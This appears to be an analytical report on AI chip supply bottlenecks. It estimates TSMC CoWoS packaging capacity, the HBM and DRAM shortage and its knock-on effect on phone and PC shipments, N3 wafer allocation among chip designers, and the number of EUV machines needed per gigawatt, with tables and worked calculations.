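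The supply figures in the table are estimates too. For logic, Epoch AI divides TSMC's revenue from each process by a wafer price, then uses TSMC's market share to scale the result up to the whole market. In the fourth quarter of 2025, $8.01 billion of 3-nanometre revenue at $20,000 a wafer gives 400,000 wafers, 4 percent more than SemiAnalysis' estimate. For HBM, Epoch AI divides one supplier's revenue by that supplier's market share. TSMC doesn't publish its CoWoS capacity, so Epoch AI draws straight lines between analysts' year-end figures, which can miss a sudden jump when a new plant opens.

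### What the four designers used

The four US designers' share of CoWoS capacity fell from 99 to 84 percent during 2025, almost entirely in one quarter. The share was 98 percent in the last quarter of 2024 and 83 percent in the second quarter of 2025. For 2025 as a whole, it was about 87 percent. Nvidia used roughly 377,000 wafers in 2025, twice as many as in 2024.

Epoch AI has published several figures for the four designers' share of leading-edge logic. Its methodology gives 7 percent for 2024 and 10 percent for 2025, the announcement gives about 11 percent for the two years, and a separate analysis gives about 12 percent for 2025. Most of the gap between the two figures for 2025 comes from timing. The separate analysis assumes dies are made 16 weeks before the sale, so it compares 2025's chips with an earlier, smaller supply of 3.2 to 3.5 million wafers, while the methodology's quarterly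 figures for 2025 add up to 3.8 million. Both percentages imply that the four designers used around 400,000 logic wafers.

Other analysts' estimates of packaging use are close to Epoch AI's. JP Morgan put Nvidia's use in 2024 at 192,000 CoWoS wafers, compared with Epoch AI's 187,000, and AMD's use in 2025 at 52,000, compared with 55,000. Epoch AI also checks its estimates against market shares from the trade site SemiWiki, but this check is weaker because some of the model's capacity figures also came from SemiWiki.

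The model also gives the cost of the components, including parts of unsold chips.

| Spending by the four designers | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Logic | $3.1 billion | $7.0 billion |
| CoWoS | $4.0 billion | $8.3 billion |
| HBM | $12.1 billion | $31.5 billion |
| Boards, power parts and other | $2.8 billion | $5.3 billion |
| Total | $22.0 billion | $52.1 billion |

Memory accounted for about two thirds of the increase, while packaging made up only 16 percent of the 2025 total. The totals leave out networking, servers and everything else in a data centre.

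### What "Other" can hide

Epoch AI's "Other" category is the supply that the four designers didn't use. In 2025 it was about 13 percent of CoWoS supply, or some 80,000 wafers. According to Epoch AI, the category can include idle production lines, but also chips from designers outside the model, stock held by suppliers, and error, so it shouldn't be read as a measure of spare capacity.

Part of the packaging remainder is probably real demand. Epoch AI estimates that Google used 81,000 CoWoS wafers in 2025, while JP Morgan puts the figure at 96,000 for Broadcom, which makes chips for Google and other customers. If the other customers explain the whole difference, they account for about 2 of the 13 percentage points.

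In the fourth quarter of 2024, the remainder for memory, labeled "Other", was 36 percent of HBM supply, worth about $2.65 billion. It was partly the result of Chinese companies stockpiling HBM before US export controls took effect. SemiAnalysis estimates that Samsung shipped them seven million stacks in December alone, which Epoch AI values at $1.3 to $1.7 billion, at least half of the remainder. The annual remainders are more reliable than the quarterly ones. In the first quarter of 2025, for example, estimated CoWoS demand was so close to supply that in many of the simulation's draws the four designers used more than the total supply.

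### Capacity from 2023 to 2028

All the totals in the next table come from analysts, the trade press or supply-chain sources. TSMC has confirmed none of them.

| Date | CoWoS wafers per month | Origin |
|---|---|---|
| End of 2023 | 13,000–16,000 | SemiWiki |
| End of 2024 | 35,000–40,000 | SemiWiki |
| End of 2025 | 65,000–75,000 | SemiWiki, TrendForce |
| End of 2026 | over 130,000 | equipment makers |
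| 2027 | about 200,000, perhaps 240,000–260,000 by year-end | equipment makers, market talk |
| 2028 | 260,000 | Taiwanese press |

The 2026 and 2027 figures appear in Eastmoney's *消息称台积电CoWoS 2027年月产能目标至少20万片* (2026), a Chinese repost of a report from Taiwan. It adds that the original plan for the end of 2026 was 110,000 wafers a month, which is also the top of the range that Epoch AI used for that date. Chen's *TSMC CoWoS output reportedly to reach at least 200K wafers in 2027* (2026) takes its "at least 200,000" for 2027 from the same market talk, so the two articles count as one piece of evidence. The 2028 figure comes from AsiaAI.FYI's *TSMC's CoWoS Shortage* (2026), which summarizes another Taiwanese report. It matches the optimistic figure for the end of 2027, so the sources differ by about a year on when TSMC will reach 260,000.

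TSMC's own disclosures are less specific. In the *Q2 2026 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2026), chief executive C.C. Wei says the company is building 13 plants in Taiwan for leading-edge chips and advanced packaging, and that its new investment in Arizona includes packaging plants, but he gives no number of wafers.

If the outside figures are right, packaging capacity grew about 2.6-fold in 2024 and 1.9-fold in both 2025 and 2026, and will grow about 1.5-fold in 2027. Computing power sold has been growing about 2.5-fold a year. The difference has to come from more compute per packaging wafer, as with the move from the H100 to the B300. Yields already exceed 98 percent, according to *TSMC CoWoS yields top 98% as capacity expands* (Chen, 2026), so improving them can add almost nothing.

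The 2026 figure also fits the sales trend. If capacity rises evenly from 70,000 to 130,000 wafers a month during the year, TSMC will have packaged chips for sale in 2026 on about 1.1 million wafers. If all of these wafers carried B300s, they would hold 42 million H100e, or 36 million if the four designers take 85 percent of the wafers. The previous section's extrapolation put sales in 2026 at 33 million H100e. The 36 million is only slightly higher, and some wafers carry weaker chips, which narrows the gap.

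### Other ways to package a chip

Intel's EMIB (Embedded Multi-die Interconnect Bridge) is the alternative attracting the most interest. It puts small silicon bridges into the substrate only where two dies meet, so it needs no interposer covering the whole package. This helps most with very large packages, whose interposers waste much of the round wafer they are cut from. Some cloud companies were considering a switch as their own chips grew, according to TrendForce's *AI Boom Drives Demand for Ultra-Large Packaging* (2025). Since then, the yield of a newer version, EMIB-T, has reportedly improved significantly, and TrendForce notes that TSMC is said to be working on something similar. But TrendForce expects CoWoS-L to remain the mainstream choice for AI chips through 2028, according to a release listed by I-Connect007 in September 2026.

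Outside packaging firms can relieve the shortage sooner. TrendForce's *AI Competition Turns into a Supply Chain Arms Race* (2026) describes how SPIL and Amkor have gained orders that TSMC couldn't handle. *TSMC's CoWoS capacity remains 'extremely tight' as OSAT partners ramp expansion* (Wang, 2026) reports that such firms were expanding by July. Counts of TSMC's capacity alone will increasingly miss packages that these firms and Intel complete.

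TSMC also plans to replace the round wafer with a rectangular panel, in a process called CoPoS (Chip-on-Panel-on-Substrate). A panel of 310 by 310 millimetres has 36 percent more area than a wafer, but its shape matters more. With a 3-millimetre rim on both, a panel fits nine square packages, each with the area of nine reticles, while a wafer fits five. However, large panels tend to warp. TrendForce (2026) expects pilot production in 2027 and mass production in the second half of 2028. Wei said in July 2026 that an alternative to CoWoS needed about another year to mature before customers could use it in production. Both statements can be right if volumes stay small at first, in which case panels will add little to supply before late 2028.

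### Why packaging eased, and why it is tight again

Packaging was the easiest of the main inputs to expand. Interposer wiring is coarser than the wiring on processor dies, so it doesn't require EUV machines. Packaging tools take seven to nine months from order to delivery, according to the same supply-chain reports that give the 2027 target. Packaging also costs less to expand. TSMC has assigned 70 to 80 percent of its $60 to $64 billion capital budget for 2026 to advanced chip processes, and only 10 to 20 percent to packaging, testing, masks and other items combined.

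New capacity may not explain the whole drop from 99 to 84 percent, though. By late 2025 memory had become the binding constraint, and a memory shortage leaves packaging lines idle even when customers want more chips. Part of the apparent slack in packaging was then due to that shortage and would disappear as soon as more memory arrived.

The average also combines two versions of CoWoS, and in mid-2025 stocks of CoWoS-S packages built up while CoWoS-L, which Nvidia needed for Blackwell, remained scarce. This may explain why TSMC's management still described packaging as very tight in October 2025, when Epoch AI's figures showed it easing. Management's description comes from VectorShift's summary of the company's earnings call.

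The evidence for a renewed shortage in 2026 is strong. In July, Wei called packaging capacity "so tight that now it limits my customers' growth". He was answering a question about competition from Intel, so he had some reason to play down the threat. But he also said that outside packaging would help TSMC sell more wafers, which makes sense only if some customers could get processor dies but not the packaging for them. Wafers are also scarce. In January, TSMC's management named its wafer supply as the main limit on AI, according to Statementdog's *台積電 ADR (TSM) 2025 Q4 法說會逐字稿*. Which shortage a designer runs into first depends on what it reserved. TrendForce reports that Nvidia secured wafers, packaging and memory early, while delays in securing components held back Google.

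CoWoS was still in short supply late in the third quarter, according to *TSMC 3nm, 2nm, and CoWoS stay tight* (Chen, 2026). In late October, Tom's Hardware's *TSMC reportedly weighs 20% CoWoS price increase* described a possible rise that TSMC hasn't confirmed. At Epoch AI's price of $17,000 per CoWoS-L wafer, packaging one B300 in the worked example costs about $1,130, so a 20 percent rise would add about $230 to a chip that sells for $43,000. That would hardly reduce demand, so customers will have to wait for new packaging lines. TrendForce expects the shortage to begin easing slightly by 2027.

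## High-bandwidth memory and the wider memory shortage

Every AI chip package needs memory as well as packaging capacity, and memory supply is harder to expand. High-bandwidth memory (HBM) is made from DRAM, using the same kind of wafers and the same fabs as the memory in phones, laptops and ordinary servers. When AI chips use more of this manufacturing capacity, less is left for those products.

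### How a stack is built and what it costs in wafers

An HBM stack usually consists of eight or twelve DRAM dies on top of a base die that manages data traffic. The manufacturer etches thousands of narrow holes through each die, fills them with metal, grinds the silicon thinner than a human hair and bonds the dies one above another. The metal columns are called through-silicon vias. They let a stack exchange data over 1,024 wires at once, or 2,048 in the newest generation (HBM4), compared with 64 for an ordinary memory module.

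The vias and the circuits that drive so many wires take up area that could have held memory cells, so each wafer provides fewer bits. One bad die or joint can also ruin a whole stack. If each layer has a 99 percent chance of working, about 89 percent of twelve-layer stacks and 85 percent of sixteen-layer stacks will work. *The Great AI Silicon Shortage*, an analysis from SemiAnalysis (Chiam, Xie and Wang, 2026), reports that memory makers also find it hard to achieve acceptable yields at the speed Nvidia wants for HBM4, about 11 gigabits per second per wire.

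Chiam and colleagues estimate that HBM takes about three times as much wafer capacity per bit as ordinary DRAM. They expect the ratio to approach four with HBM4 and to rise again with its successor in 2027. Ke (2026), in *Single 32-bit Sub-Channel DDR5 DIMMs*, also uses the threefold ratio, but takes it from other industry analysts rather than measuring it separately.

If r is this ratio, moving wafers from ordinary DRAM to HBM reduces the total supply of memory:

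lost bits = wafers moved × bits per ordinary wafer × (1 − 1/r)

Suppose, for illustration, that a manufacturer processes 100,000 wafers a month, each holding 2 terabytes of ordinary DRAM, and switches 10,000 of them to HBM.

| Monthly output | Before | After, r = 3 | After, r = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary DRAM | 200,000 TB | 180,000 TB | 180,000 TB |
| HBM | 0 | 6,700 TB | 5,000 TB |
| Total | 200,000 TB | 186,700 TB | 185,000 TB |
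| AI chips supplied, at 288 GB each | 0 | 23,000 | 17,000 |

Moving a tenth of the wafers from ordinary DRAM to high-bandwidth memory cuts total memory output by about 7 percent. The 20,000 terabytes of ordinary DRAM would have equipped 1.25 million laptops with 16 gigabytes of memory. One AI chip displaces the memory of 54 such laptops at the older ratio and 72 at the newer one.

The figures that Chiam and colleagues published in March imply total DRAM demand of about 396 billion gigabits in 2026, with HBM accounting for about 35 billion, or 9 percent. If HBM takes three times as much wafer area per bit as other DRAM, it would use about 23 percent of DRAM wafers. Ke cites a similar projection, that AI will use about 20 percent of DRAM wafers in 2026.

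### Memory per chip and per unit of compute

HBM has also become the largest cost in an AI chip. Epoch AI estimates that memory rose from about half of the four US designers' component costs at the start of 2024 to about two thirds at the end of 2025, as chips with far more memory replaced earlier ones. *Memory Scarcity, Open Models, and the Restructuring of the AI Industry, 2026–2030* (Matsuoka, 2026) puts memory at only 40 to 50 percent of an accelerator's component costs but gives no breakdown, so Epoch AI's estimate is better supported.

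| Chip | HBM | H100e (8-bit) | HBM per H100e |
|---|---|---|---|
| H100 | 80 GB | 1 | 80 GB |
| H200 | 141 GB | 1 | 141 GB |
| B300 | 288 GB | 2.5 | 115 GB |
| Rubin | 288 GB | 8.8 | 33 GB |

Rubin breaks the trend. It has no more memory than the B300 but 3.5 times the 8-bit speed, so the same supply of HBM now supports much more compute. Memory relative to compute falls less in 16-bit arithmetic, to 71 gigabytes per H100e. The relief may be brief, because Chiam and colleagues expect the next version, Rubin Ultra, to carry about four times as much memory.

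The price per bit is rising too. TrendForce expects HBM4 to cost between $3 and $5.50 per gigabit in 2027, according to EconoTimes' *TrendForce Sees DRAM Price Growth Slowing After 2026 Fourth Quarter* (2026). That is $24 to $44 per gigabyte, or $6,900 to $12,700 for the memory in one Rubin GPU. The B300's memory costs $4,300 at the $15 per gigabyte used in the previous section's example.

### How the shortage spread

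Epoch AI dates the start of the HBM shortage to the first quarter of 2025, when the four designers' share of world supply jumped. Part of that jump reflected the end of Chinese stockpiling under export controls rather than scarcity, and the American share would have risen even if American demand had not grown. The later increase came from real growth in demand, as the B300 and Google's TPU v7 both needed far more memory than their predecessors. By May 2026 all three suppliers had effectively sold out. Large customers had reportedly offered to pay for new production lines at SK hynix, including the EUV machines.

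Prices of ordinary DRAM then rose much faster than any producer's output. Matsuoka reports that contract prices rose about 90 percent in the first quarter of 2026. For the next three quarters, 东方财富网's *机构：预估Q4 DRAM合约价环比涨20%* (2026) gives increases of about 80, 40 and 20 percent, from press reports that TrendForce relayed. TrendForce's own forecast for the fourth quarter is lower, at 10 to 15 percent, and the 2027 figures below are also its forecasts, as EconoTimes reports them.

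| Quarter | Rise | Price level (Q4 2025 = 1) |
|---|---|---|
| Q1 2026 | about 90% | 1.9 |
| Q2 2026 | about 80% | 3.4 |
| Q3 2026 | about 40% | 4.8 |
| Q4 2026 | 10–20% | 5.3–5.7 |
| Q1 2027 | 5–10% | 5.5–6.3 |
| Q2 2027 | 3–8% | 5.7–6.8 |
| Q3 2027 | 0–5% | 5.7–7.2 |
| Q4 2027 | 0–5% | 5.7–7.5 |

The price rises come from different surveys and products, so the last column is only a rough guide. Some buyers also pay less than the market price. *記憶體漲價潮再起 DRAM、NAND第4季同步上漲* (蘇, 2026) notes that long-term agreements for server memory keep prices within a set range, so some sellers' prices have lagged behind the market.

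TrendForce expects DRAM revenue to grow 69 percent in 2027, to $1.15 trillion, according to 金融界's *TrendForce预测2027年DRAM产值1.15万亿美元 合约价涨幅逐季放缓* (2026). The table implies that the average price in 2027 would be 47 to 76 percent above the 2026 average, mostly because of increases that have already happened. Revenue could therefore grow that much with hardly any additional memory.

Buyers without long-term contracts are in the worst position. Han (2026), in *DRAM price gains fall short as supply shrinks up to 50%*, reports that industry sources expect DRAM supply from the leading manufacturers to shrink by 30 to 50 percent for two to three quarters. This figure probably refers to the supply left after contract customers have taken their share, which goes to firms such as module makers that buy chips and assemble them into memory sticks. Total output is unlikely to fall that much, because fabs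 are running full and TrendForce expects output to grow in 2027.

### Who gives up supply

In December 2026 the market researcher IDC published new forecasts for phones and PCs, and named demand from AI data centres as the main cause of the decline. The figures in the table come from *New report says your next phone could be up to 30% more* (Gangwar, 2026), except for the 2026 phone total and the 2025 PC total, which were calculated from IDC's percentages.

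| Shipments | 2025 | 2026 | 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smartphones | 1.27 billion | 1.09 billion | 953 million |
| of which under $200 | 533 million | 285 million | 180 million |
| PCs | 296 million | 255 million | 227 million |

Sales of phones under $200 fall by 353 million over the two years, more than the fall in the whole market. Some of these phones will move into a higher price class because they cost more, but the people who drop out of the market are mostly buyers of the cheapest models. iPhone shipments fall by only 2.8 percent in 2027. Total spending on phones rises slightly, to $650 billion, because the average price goes up by 28.7 percent in 2026 and another 16.5 percent in 2027.

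In August, IDC's Popal, Jeronimo and Reith (2026) forecast in *Smartphone Shipments Set for Record 16.7% Drop in 2026* that smartphone shipments would fall by 16.7 percent that year. IDC now forecasts a 14 percent fall, although shipments fell by 22 percent in the third quarter, according to its *Global Smartphone Shipments Drop Record High of 22% in Q3 2026* (2026). But IDC's December forecast for 2027 is 72 million phones lower than its August one, so the total loss of shipments now looks larger, with more of it coming in 2027.

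IDC also estimates that supply agreements and locked-in AI orders cover about half of the available capacity for DRAM and NAND, the flash memory used for storage. This figure is better read as the share that new buyers can't bid for than as AI's share of memory, because phone makers also sign supply agreements. In November, Apple was reportedly close to a multiyear DRAM contract with Samsung.

PC makers have been somewhat protected so far because manufacturers agreed their 2026 volumes in advance. 蘇 warns that supply for PCs may shrink in 2027 as production lines move to server memory. Some suppliers are looking for ways to use less memory. Ke, an engineer at the hardware maker GIGABYTE, analyses modules with half the usual number of DRAM dies, which would make 8-gigabyte modules possible with current chips. These modules would slow office work by an estimated 2 to 8 percent, but would slow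 language models running on the processor by 40 to 60 percent.

### When more memory arrives

The quickest way to increase supply is to upgrade existing production lines. *Memory Mania* (Patel, Wang and Xie, 2026) reports that Samsung's newest DRAM process produces about 70 percent more bits per wafer than the one two generations earlier. The gain comes slowly, because early yields are low and lines lose output while engineers install new equipment. DRAM density has only about doubled in the past decade, compared with a hundredfold increase per decade when the technology was improving fastest.

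Anything larger needs new cleanrooms, the dust-free halls where fabs make chips. Matsuoka expects meaningful output from new fabs only in 2027 and 2028. DoNews' *DRAM供给持续紧张，NAND将于2027下半年趋宽松* (2026), a machine-written summary of a July TrendForce forecast, puts most of the new DRAM capacity in the second half of 2027 and its effective output in 2028.

In line with that timetable, IDC expects relief in the second half of 2028, because the first new capacity will probably go to AI and servers. TrendForce and Counterpoint both think DRAM prices could level off during 2027, but phones would not become cheap again if prices stayed at about six times those of late 2025. Two companies that profit from scarcity are more pessimistic. SK hynix's leadership has warned that the shortage could last until 2030, and the module maker ADATA has spoken of another ten years, according to the headline of TechSpot's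 *NAND shortages could finally ease in 2027* (2026).

The industry's history suggests the shortage could also end early. Patel and colleagues show that previous memory booms tended to peak and turn down within one or two years. After the Windows boom of 1993 and 1994, companies announced about 50 fab projects in two years, and prices fell by more than 60 percent. During the pandemic, customers placed double and triple orders to secure supply, which made real demand hard to see. Patel and colleagues still expect the current boom to be larger and last longer.

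From the fourth quarter of 2026, some cloud companies cut their orders for server memory and storage drives, according to IT之家's *TrendForce下调2027年存储器产值预估，DRAM合约价下半年有望持平* (2026). Other cloud companies quickly took the DRAM, but no one took up the NAND, and TrendForce now expects a NAND oversupply, with prices falling from the second quarter of 2027. If demand holds, the best-supported date for the DRAM shortage to ease is the second half of 2028. It could ease sooner if buyers cut their orders, which they can do much faster than manufacturers can open fabs.

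### Does memory limit AI compute?

Memory makers can produce more HBM without a new fab by diverting wafers from consumer products. Chiam and colleagues calculated that a 25 percent cut in consumer shipments would free 27.7 billion gigabits of memory, which they compare to nearly 80 percent of the year's HBM demand. However, that figure counts bits of ordinary DRAM. HBM requires three or four times as many wafers per bit, so the freed wafers would meet only 20 to 27 percent of that demand.

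IDC's figures for 2027 are close to this scenario, with shipments of phones and PCs about a quarter below their 2025 level. That reduction would provide at most about a quarter more HBM for AI. The actual increase would probably be smaller, because the cheap phones that disappear contain less memory than average.

AI servers also compete for ordinary DRAM. Each general-purpose processor in a Rubin rack has 1,536 gigabytes of it, three times as much as in the previous generation. With 36 of these processors, a rack holds 55 terabytes of ordinary DRAM and 21 terabytes of HBM. If HBM takes four times as many wafers per gigabyte, the rack's HBM uses as many wafers as 83 terabytes of ordinary DRAM, so counting only HBM misses about 40 percent of the rack's demand for DRAM wafers.

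Price can shift the balance further, but it currently favors ordinary DRAM in part. Chiam and colleagues found in March that profit margins on ordinary DRAM had matched or exceeded those on HBM sold under existing contracts. At a ratio of four, a wafer of HBM4 sold at TrendForce's 2027 prices brings in the same revenue as a wafer of ordinary DRAM sold at $6 to $11 per gigabyte. Because stacking HBM costs extra, manufacturers would prefer ordinary DRAM even at somewhat lower prices.

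AI companies can afford to pay more for memory. Even at the top of TrendForce's price range, HBM would make up less than a fifth of the $72,000 that Matsuoka assumes for a Rubin GPU in 2027, while a phone maker facing the same increase has to raise the price of a $150 phone or stop selling it. If HBM makers doubled their output at a ratio of three, they would need about 46 percent of all DRAM wafers instead of 23 percent, and ordinary DRAM would lose 30 percent of its output. Manufacturers have enough wafers to do this, but they can't quickly get the equipment for etching vias, bonding and testing, or the cleanroom space to put it in.

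For 2026, memory and packaging seem to allow similar amounts of compute. The 35 billion gigabits of HBM demand would be enough for about 15 million chips with 288 gigabytes each. If all of them were B300s, they would provide 38 million H100e before packaging losses, compared with the previous section's packaging estimate of 36 to 42 million. So doubling the supply of HBM alone would not have doubled the number of AI chips.

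In 2027 memory will still limit how many AI packages designers can build, but it should limit raw compute less. As buyers move from the B300 to Rubin, 8-bit compute could grow 3.5-fold without any increase in HBM. Inference gains less from that change because it depends more on memory.

High memory prices can also reduce compute by using up budgets. TrendForce's *Memory Prices Soar; DRAM and NAND Flash to Account for 68%* (2026) estimated in August that memory would take 47 percent of large cloud companies' capital expenditure in 2026 and 68 percent in 2027, while total capital expenditure grew by half. For every $100 these companies spend in 2026, $53 would go to processors, buildings, power and everything else besides memory. In 2027 that would fall to $48 out of $150, a drop of 9 percent. The estimate now looks too pessimistic, because it requires these companies' spending on memory to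 more than double, while TrendForce's lower November forecast has the whole memory market growing by only 56 percent.

### A scenario study of memory scarcity

Satoshi Matsuoka, a supercomputing researcher at the Japanese institute RIKEN, published the scenario study in July 2026. It compares a future in which HBM prices return to normal from 2028 with one in which they stay high until 2030. Its unit is the cost of moving a petabyte of data out of memory, which suits inference:

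cost per petabyte = (chip price × 1.5 ÷ hours in four years + hourly electricity and operations) ÷ petabytes moved per hour

A B300 bought for $55,000 in 2026 costs $2.75 an hour and moves 15.8 petabytes in that time, so each petabyte costs $0.174. An H100 that its owner has already paid off costs $0.054 per petabyte. A newcomer therefore pays 3.2 times as much as an established owner. Matsuoka argues that this gap will narrow in 2027 but never close.

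High memory prices explain only part of the cost gap between newcomers and established chip owners. In 2029, a newcomer pays about 3.3 times as much as an established owner if HBM prices return to normal, and 4.2 times as much if they don't. Most of the gap exists because the newcomer has to buy a new chip while the established owner's is already paid for, which would favour established owners in any market.

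The study assumes a price for the whole chip in each scenario, for instance $58,000 or $78,000 for a Rubin GPU in 2028, rather than deriving prices from the supply of memory. The $20,000 difference is more than all of the GPU's HBM would cost at the top of TrendForce's range for 2027. The higher price is possible only if HBM becomes much more expensive than that, or if Nvidia adds a large profit margin to the increase in memory costs.

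The forecast for training costs depends on a similar assumption. Matsuoka starts from $1.5 billion for a frontier training run in 2026 and assumes that compute per run grows 2.5-fold a year. A run in 2030 would then cost $18 billion if the cost of each operation falls 25 percent a year, or $38 billion if it falls only 10 percent a year because memory stays expensive. The study's own chip prices don't show which rate is right, since the price per H100e falls by 63 percent in 8-bit arithmetic but by 19 percent in 16-bit from the B300 to Rubin.

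Matsuoka assigned probabilities to the five scenarios by judgement. He first gave 15 percent to a crash in which prices for AI services collapse and memory goes from shortage to glut, then raised it to 30 before settling on 25. A more serious problem for estimating compute is that the study takes growth in installed capacity from announced spending, so capacity grows 2.6-fold by 2029 whether or not memory stays scarce. In this model, scarce memory makes chips more expensive but doesn't limit how many can be built.

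## Leading-edge wafers and the lithography machines that limit them

When AI chip designers used only about a tenth of the world's leading-edge logic wafers, they could get more by outbidding makers of phone and PC chips. That became harder when nearly all the main AI chips moved to TSMC's 3-nanometre family, N3, at about the same time. TSMC can build more fabs, but every new one needs EUV lithography machines, and ASML will ship only about 65 of the standard type in 2026.

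### How N3 became scarce

In 2025 the four US designers could have doubled their output by taking 11 percent of the leading-edge wafers that went to other buyers. As AI's share of these wafers grows, there is less left to take from other buyers.

| AI's share of wafers | Cut in other buyers' wafers for 10% more AI chips | Largest possible increase in AI chips |
|---|---|---|
| 10% (all leading-edge logic, 2025) | 1% | 900% |
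| 60% (N3, 2026) | 15% | 67% |
| 86% (N3, 2027) | 61% | 16% |

Chiam and colleagues estimate that AI takes just under 60 percent of N3 output in 2026 and 86 percent in 2027. Their figures cover a single process family and include the general-purpose processors and networking chips in AI servers. Epoch AI's 10 percent covers only AI chips, across all leading-edge processes. The different definitions therefore explain part of the increase from 10 to 60 percent, but not the rise from 60 to 86.

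TSMC began selling N3 wafers in 2023, mainly for phones and PCs. The first version had yield problems and cost too much for the extra density it offered, so most customers waited for a cheaper version that needs fewer EUV passes. Nvidia used an older process for its Blackwell chips and is moving to N3 with Rubin. Amazon is moving to N3 with Trainium3, while Google and AMD moved slightly earlier. A Rubin rack also uses N3 for its general-purpose processors, its switches and some of the chips that drive its optical links.

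TSMC was slow to prepare for the AI build-out, which began in late 2022. Its capital expenditure did not pass its previous peak until 2025. Chiam and colleagues expected the N3 lines to run at more than 100 percent of their nominal capacity in the second half of 2026, with TSMC moving some production steps to other fabs to free up space. Further expansion requires new cleanrooms, and they expected TSMC to fall short of demand for two years.

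Phones account for 437,000 N3 wafers in 2026. The same analysts estimate that a quarter of those wafers would make about 700,000 Rubin GPUs, or 1.75 gigawatts at 2.5 kilowatts each. In March it seemed possible that weak phone sales would free some of these wafers for AI chips. IDC's later forecasts make this less likely, because most of the lost sales are phones under $200, while N3 chips go into iPhones and other expensive models. The slump in phone sales frees memory but few N3 wafers, and Apple's move to the next process, N2, will free more of them than the slump does.

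### Who gets the wafers

Dylan Patel, the founder of SemiAnalysis, said in *Deep dive on the 3 big bottlenecks to scaling AI compute*, a March 2026 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, that TSMC has not raised its prices the way memory makers have. When a supplier doesn't ration by price, who gets its output depends more on who orders first and how firm those orders are.

Nvidia asked TSMC for N3 capacity well before Google or Amazon did. It offered orders that it could neither cancel nor return, and possibly deposits. TSMC also asked memory and circuit board makers whether there would be enough of the other parts, and learned that Nvidia had secured its memory. Google and Amazon ordered later, partly because some of their chips were delayed. The interviewer recalled that SemiAnalysis' figures gave Nvidia more than 70 percent of N3 capacity in 2027. If AI as a whole gets 86 percent,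 the other AI designers would share about 16 percent.

According to Patel, Google asked for more TPU capacity too late to get all it wanted for 2026. In the third quarter of 2025, its requests rose several times within six weeks, largely to supply Anthropic. Google's own demand then jumped, and it asked for more, but TSMC could offer only 5 to 10 percent extra for 2026. Patel says Google now has to fill some of its data centres with Nvidia GPUs, although its own TPUs would serve it better. TSMC doesn't publish its allocations. Patel pieced this account together from wafer orders and data-centre contracts, and he describes it as his own narrative.

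TSMC also favours steady customers. Patel says it would rather give wafers to Amazon's Graviton, a general-purpose processor, than to Trainium, and to AMD's processors than to AMD's GPUs, because it expects demand for ordinary processors to grow slowly and reliably. This seems to conflict with Chiam and colleagues' finding that AI customers get clear priority over consumer electronics. But the phone market is saturated, so it offers TSMC stability without growth, whereas server processors offer some of each. AI chips also bring in more money because they have larger dies and complex packaging.

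### EUV passes for one gigawatt

Before each exposure, a fab coats the wafer with a light-sensitive chemical. In one pass, the lithography machine projects a mask's pattern onto dozens of reticle-sized fields, one at a time, until it has covered the wafer. Other equipment then deposits and etches material and cleans the wafer before it returns for the next pattern. An N3 wafer needs about 70 masks. About 20 of them use EUV, and the rest use older machines with deep ultraviolet (DUV) light.

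Patel used these numbers to estimate how many EUV machines it takes to supply one gigawatt of Rubin chips.

| Wafers | Number | EUV passes per wafer | EUV passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| N3 | 55,000 | 20 | 1.1 million |
| 5-nanometre logic | 6,000 | not given | 0.9 million together with DRAM |
| DRAM | 170,000 | not given | |
| Total | 231,000 | | about 2 million |

The 0.9 million comes to roughly five passes per DRAM wafer. Patel assumes that a machine exposes 75 wafers an hour and runs 90 percent of the time, or 7,884 hours a year. At that rate, it completes about 591,000 passes a year, so a gigawatt needs 3.4 machines, which he rounds to 3.5.

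Those machines cost about $1.2 billion, compared with roughly $50 billion for the gigawatt of data-centre capacity. They also work for a decade or more, supplying another gigawatt every year. Even if ASML doubled its prices, computing power would cost hardly any more, so price does little to limit demand for the machines.

Patel estimates capacity in 2030 by starting with the 250 to 300 lithography machines that chipmakers already had and adding 70 in 2026, 80 in 2027 and a number that rises gradually to 100 in 2030. The total is about 700 machines, which at three and a half machines per gigawatt could make 200 gigawatts of AI chips a year. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wants to add a gigawatt a week by then, and the resulting 52 gigawatts a year would take about a quarter of that capacity.

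The whole calculation fits in one formula:

gigawatts per year = machines × wafers per hour × 7,884 × AI's share of passes ÷ passes per gigawatt

With Patel's numbers and an AI share of 100 percent, the calculation gives 207 gigawatts before rounding. He notes that AI won't get every pass and that he ignored improvements in the machines.

### Are the wafer counts right?

The estimate of 55,000 N3 wafers is close to what SemiAnalysis' other published figures imply. If 109,000 phone wafers can make 700,000 Rubin GPUs, then the 400,000 GPUs in a gigawatt under Nvidia's design need about 62,000 wafers. Both estimates come from SemiAnalysis, so the comparison only tests whether the firm's figures are consistent.

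An estimate based on die size is much lower. In the packaging section's example, 541,000 B300s used 24,500 logic wafers, or one wafer for every 22 GPUs. Rubin also has two large processor dies, so at the same rate 400,000 Rubin GPUs would need only about 18,000 wafers. The rack's other N3 chips explain part of the difference, and lower yields on a new design may explain more, but Patel gives no breakdown. If 18,000 were right, a gigawatt would take about 1.26 million passes, and the ceiling would rise from 207 to 328 gigawatts.

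The memory figure could instead be too low. The previous section assumed, for illustration, that a wafer holds 2 terabytes of ordinary DRAM or a third as much HBM. At that density, the HBM for 400,000 Rubin GPUs would take 173,000 wafers, slightly more than Patel's total of 170,000, and the racks' ordinary DRAM would take another 153,000. Real wafers may hold more, which would reduce both numbers, but Patel's total probably leaves out some of the memory in an AI server.

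Memory needs are also growing. Rubin Ultra should have about four times Rubin's HBM on twice as many processor dies. If its power use doubles with the number of dies, each gigawatt will need twice as much HBM. Doubling the DRAM wafers adds about 0.8 million passes and lowers the ceiling to 148 gigawatts.

The number of EUV passes per wafer is also rising, because memory makers are replacing several DUV exposures with a single EUV one. Two more EUV passes per DRAM wafer would lower Patel's ceiling by about 15 percent, to 177 gigawatts.

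### How fast the machines work

ASML rates its machines at about three times the speed Patel assumes. In April, ASML (2026) said it had raised the throughput of its current model, the NXE:3800E, from 220 to 230 wafers an hour. The next model, the NXE:3800F, will reach 260, and the company expects 330 by 2031. At 230 wafers an hour, a gigawatt needs 1.1 machines, and 700 machines could supply 635 gigawatts a year.

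A lithography machine's throughput rating assumes a fixed dose of light for each exposure. Many production layers need a higher dose, which takes longer, and machines also sit idle during maintenance or when no wafers are ready. Older machines are slower even without these delays.

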